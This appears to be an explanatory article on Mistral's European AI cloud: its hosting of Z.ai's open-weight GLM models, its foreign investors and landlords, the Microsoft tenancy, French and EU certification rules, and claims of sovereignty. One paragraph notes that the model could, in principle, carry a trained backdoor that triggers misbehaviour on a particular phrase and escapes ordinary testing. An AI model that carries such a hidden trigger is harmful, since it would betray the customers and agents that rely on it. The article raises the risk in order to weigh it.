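Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* reports that the model has 753 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them for each token. Lacroix said Mistral decided to host it because it was an excellent open-weight model and there was no good reason to leave it out.

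European hosting removes the most obvious risk of using a Chinese AI service. A company that uses Z.ai's own service sends its prompts to Z.ai, and Chinese authorities could order Z.ai to hand them over. When Mistral runs a downloaded copy of Z.ai's model, the prompts go to Mistral. The weights are a file of numbers and can't send data to China by themselves. Z.ai also can't change Mistral's copy or take it back.

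A customer can also move the model elsewhere. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 753 GB. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 racks has 288 GB of memory, so three GPUs could hold the weights, though a working service needs extra memory for users' requests. If Mistral raised its prices, a large company could run the same model on its own server or one rented from another provider.

Running the model in Europe doesn't show how Z.ai trained it. The Next Web described sovereignty here as "jurisdiction over where the weights run, not where they came from". Mistral argues that open weights let customers see inside a model. Customers can examine the parameters, test the model and retrain it, but they can't recover a list of the documents Z.ai used or find out which ones it removed.

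According to Le Recul, Mistral serves GLM-5.2 without modifying it, so any political bias or tendency to write insecure code remains. Z.ai could also, in principle, have trained the model to misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase, which ordinary testing could easily miss. There is no public evidence that Z.ai did so, and the same doubt applies to any model whose developer keeps the training data secret. The risk is greater when the model works as an agent, because a customer's software might let it send files or change code. Limiting what the agent can access would protect the customer more than moving the server would.

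Buyers also depend on Z.ai for improvements. By December 2026, Mistral had moved on to GLM-5.4, which it made available the day Z.ai released it. Same-day hosting leaves outside researchers little time to examine a model before companies start using it. If Z.ai stopped publishing its weights, customers could keep GLM-5.4 but would have to look elsewhere for a newer model.

The US government put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025. The list restricts what other companies can supply to Z.ai, but doesn't forbid Europeans from running a model it has already published. But hosting Chinese models could make Mistral's dependence on American chips a bigger problem. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned of possible consequences for letting American AI chips be used to train or run Chinese models, although its detailed guidance concerned training for weapons and military intelligence.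 Le Recul reports that four days after Mistral's August announcement, Washington said it would ask its partners to choose sides. If Washington wanted Mistral to drop GLM, it could use its control over Nvidia's exports to apply pressure.

A buyer that wants to avoid Chinese models can use Mistral's Large 4, which performed about as well as the Chinese GLM-5.3 on the Terminal-Bench coding test. Mistral has drawn on Chinese research, however. Le Recul reports that Large 4's predecessor, Large 3, used the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, with the same number of layers but half as many "experts" (specialised parts of the network), each twice as large. Mistral appears to have trained Large 3 from scratch, and DeepSeek can't withdraw a published design, so using it doesn't make Mistral dependent on DeepSeek.

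### Who owns Mistral, and who else uses its machines?

Mistral has many foreign investors. Europe Alternatives lists Nvidia and the American venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, and notes that no single shareholder controls the company. Samsung's investment in September 2026 added a large Korean shareholder. Owning shares doesn't entitle any of these investors to read customers' data.

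A takeover would be a more serious threat to Mistral's independence. A non-EU investor generally needs the French government's approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive field such as AI research. France could block a sale to an American competitor, although a future government might choose not to.

Foreign companies also own some of the buildings. Digital Realty owns the Les Ulis site, which Mistral presents as giving it "direct control over capacity". La Clé Publique reports that Mistral has secured 96 MW at the Fouju campus, with a planned increase to 200 MW, and expects to start operating there in early 2028. Its landlord will be Campus AI, which Nvidia and MGX partly own. A landlord could refuse to renew a lease or delay an expansion, so Mistral's control over these sites depends partly on its contracts.

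Microsoft will rent some of the same capacity, but that doesn't give it access to an ECU buyer's data or bring the data under the CLOUD Act. The main risk for the buyer is that Microsoft could get priority when there are too few machines.

For Azure customers, Mistral's deal with Microsoft is only partly the alternative to American-owned models and infrastructure that SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft* (2026) says it gives regulated industries. The machines would be in France and the model might be French, but a US court could still order Microsoft to produce a customer's data if the customer's contract is with Microsoft and Microsoft controls the data.

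### What do French and EU rules require?

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs a demanding certification for cloud services called SecNumCloud, which covers technical security and protection from foreign law. The provider must have its head office in the EU and keep customers' data there. No single non-EU shareholder may own more than 24% of the provider, and non-EU shareholders together may own no more than 39%. The certification does not restrict where the chips come from.

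Mistral's own cloud does not appear to have this certification. The company hasn't published the total share held by non-EU investors, so it is unclear whether it would meet the ownership limits. Customers that need a certified service can use Mistral's products on Outscale, a cloud owned by the French software company Dassault Systèmes. Dassault Systèmes' *A New Era of Sovereign AI* describes Outscale as the first cloud to receive Europe's highest security certification. Using Mistral's products on Outscale may give some public bodies better legal protection than an ECU.

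A 2024 French law requires state bodies to protect especially sensitive data from non-EU authorities when they use commercial clouds. Most private companies can choose their own provider. Services built on American technology can still obtain SecNumCloud, the French security certification, as S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, did in December 2025 with a service built on Google's technology. It suits Mistral that certification depends more on who operates a service, and under which law, than on who invented the technology.

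No binding EU-wide equivalent appears to be in force. Governments have argued for years about whether a common certificate should include ownership rules, and the Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act is not yet law. In October 2025 the Commission published a framework for its own purchases that assesses cloud services against eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, operations and supply chain. Mistral could score well on jurisdiction and operations but badly on supply chain.

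The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to guard against unlawful access by foreign governments to non-personal data held in the EU. It also lets customers switch providers with no more than two months' notice. This right seems to conflict with the reported ban on leaving an ECU early, but the law leaves room for early-termination charges, so a buyer might be free to move its work and still owe Mistral money.

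### Is this sovereign AI?

Mistral argues that Europe can't control the AI systems its industries rely on without assured access to computing capacity. Olivier Sichel of Caisse des Dépôts went further in the August announcement. He called Mistral Compute a "European neocloud" (a company that specialises in renting out AI hardware) and said it could compete globally while "retaining control over our data and models". Some people outside France share the broader aim. Daniela Braga, who runs the data marketplace Defined.ai, argued at a conference covered by Fortune (2026) that Europe and the Middle East are needed as counterweights to American and Chinese control of advanced AI.

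Sichel's claim about data and models is mostly right for a buyer that uses Mistral's own machines, turns on zero data retention and runs open-weight models. But ECUs don't achieve Sichel's other aim, innovating "without relying on foreign actors", because much of the money Mistral spends on data centres will go to Nvidia.

The Next Web cites a contributor's argument that renting GPU capacity reinforces an "illusion of sovereignty" while the chips remain American. That is a strong objection to any claim of complete independence, but a cloud provider can cause harm faster than a chip supplier. Mistral has warned for two years that American providers could switch off European customers, and a cloud company could suspend an account within hours. If the US banned chip exports to France, the racks already installed would probably keep working for years, and Mistral would have time to look for other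 suppliers. Buyers whose capacity had not yet been built would still suffer.

The objection about foreign investors is weaker, as long as none of them controls Mistral and France can block a takeover. Microsoft's tenancy matters more because of the money involved. If Microsoft pays for a large share of the new sites, Mistral will be relying partly on a hyperscaler's revenue to become independent of hyperscalers, and will find it hard to refuse Microsoft's requests. Neither company has disclosed that share.

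Raconteur identifies a related problem with Mistral selling its models through Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud. The listings bring in revenue and customers, but work that runs on those clouds does not show that Europe can manage without those companies. ECUs partly address this because they commit customers to Mistral's own infrastructure.

La Clé Publique proposes a more practical standard: a country doesn't have to make every transistor to be sovereign, but it needs enough capacity and alternatives to have a choice. By that standard, ECUs help Europe by adding a large cloud operator that isn't American. Their effect on an individual buyer is less clear, because a company that commits for five years with no early exit has fewer choices. Amadeus, which already uses Google and Microsoft, gains a third option. A company that moved all its AI work to Mistral would mainly replace an American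 supplier with a French one, and it would still need a way to run its models elsewhere if Mistral failed to deliver.
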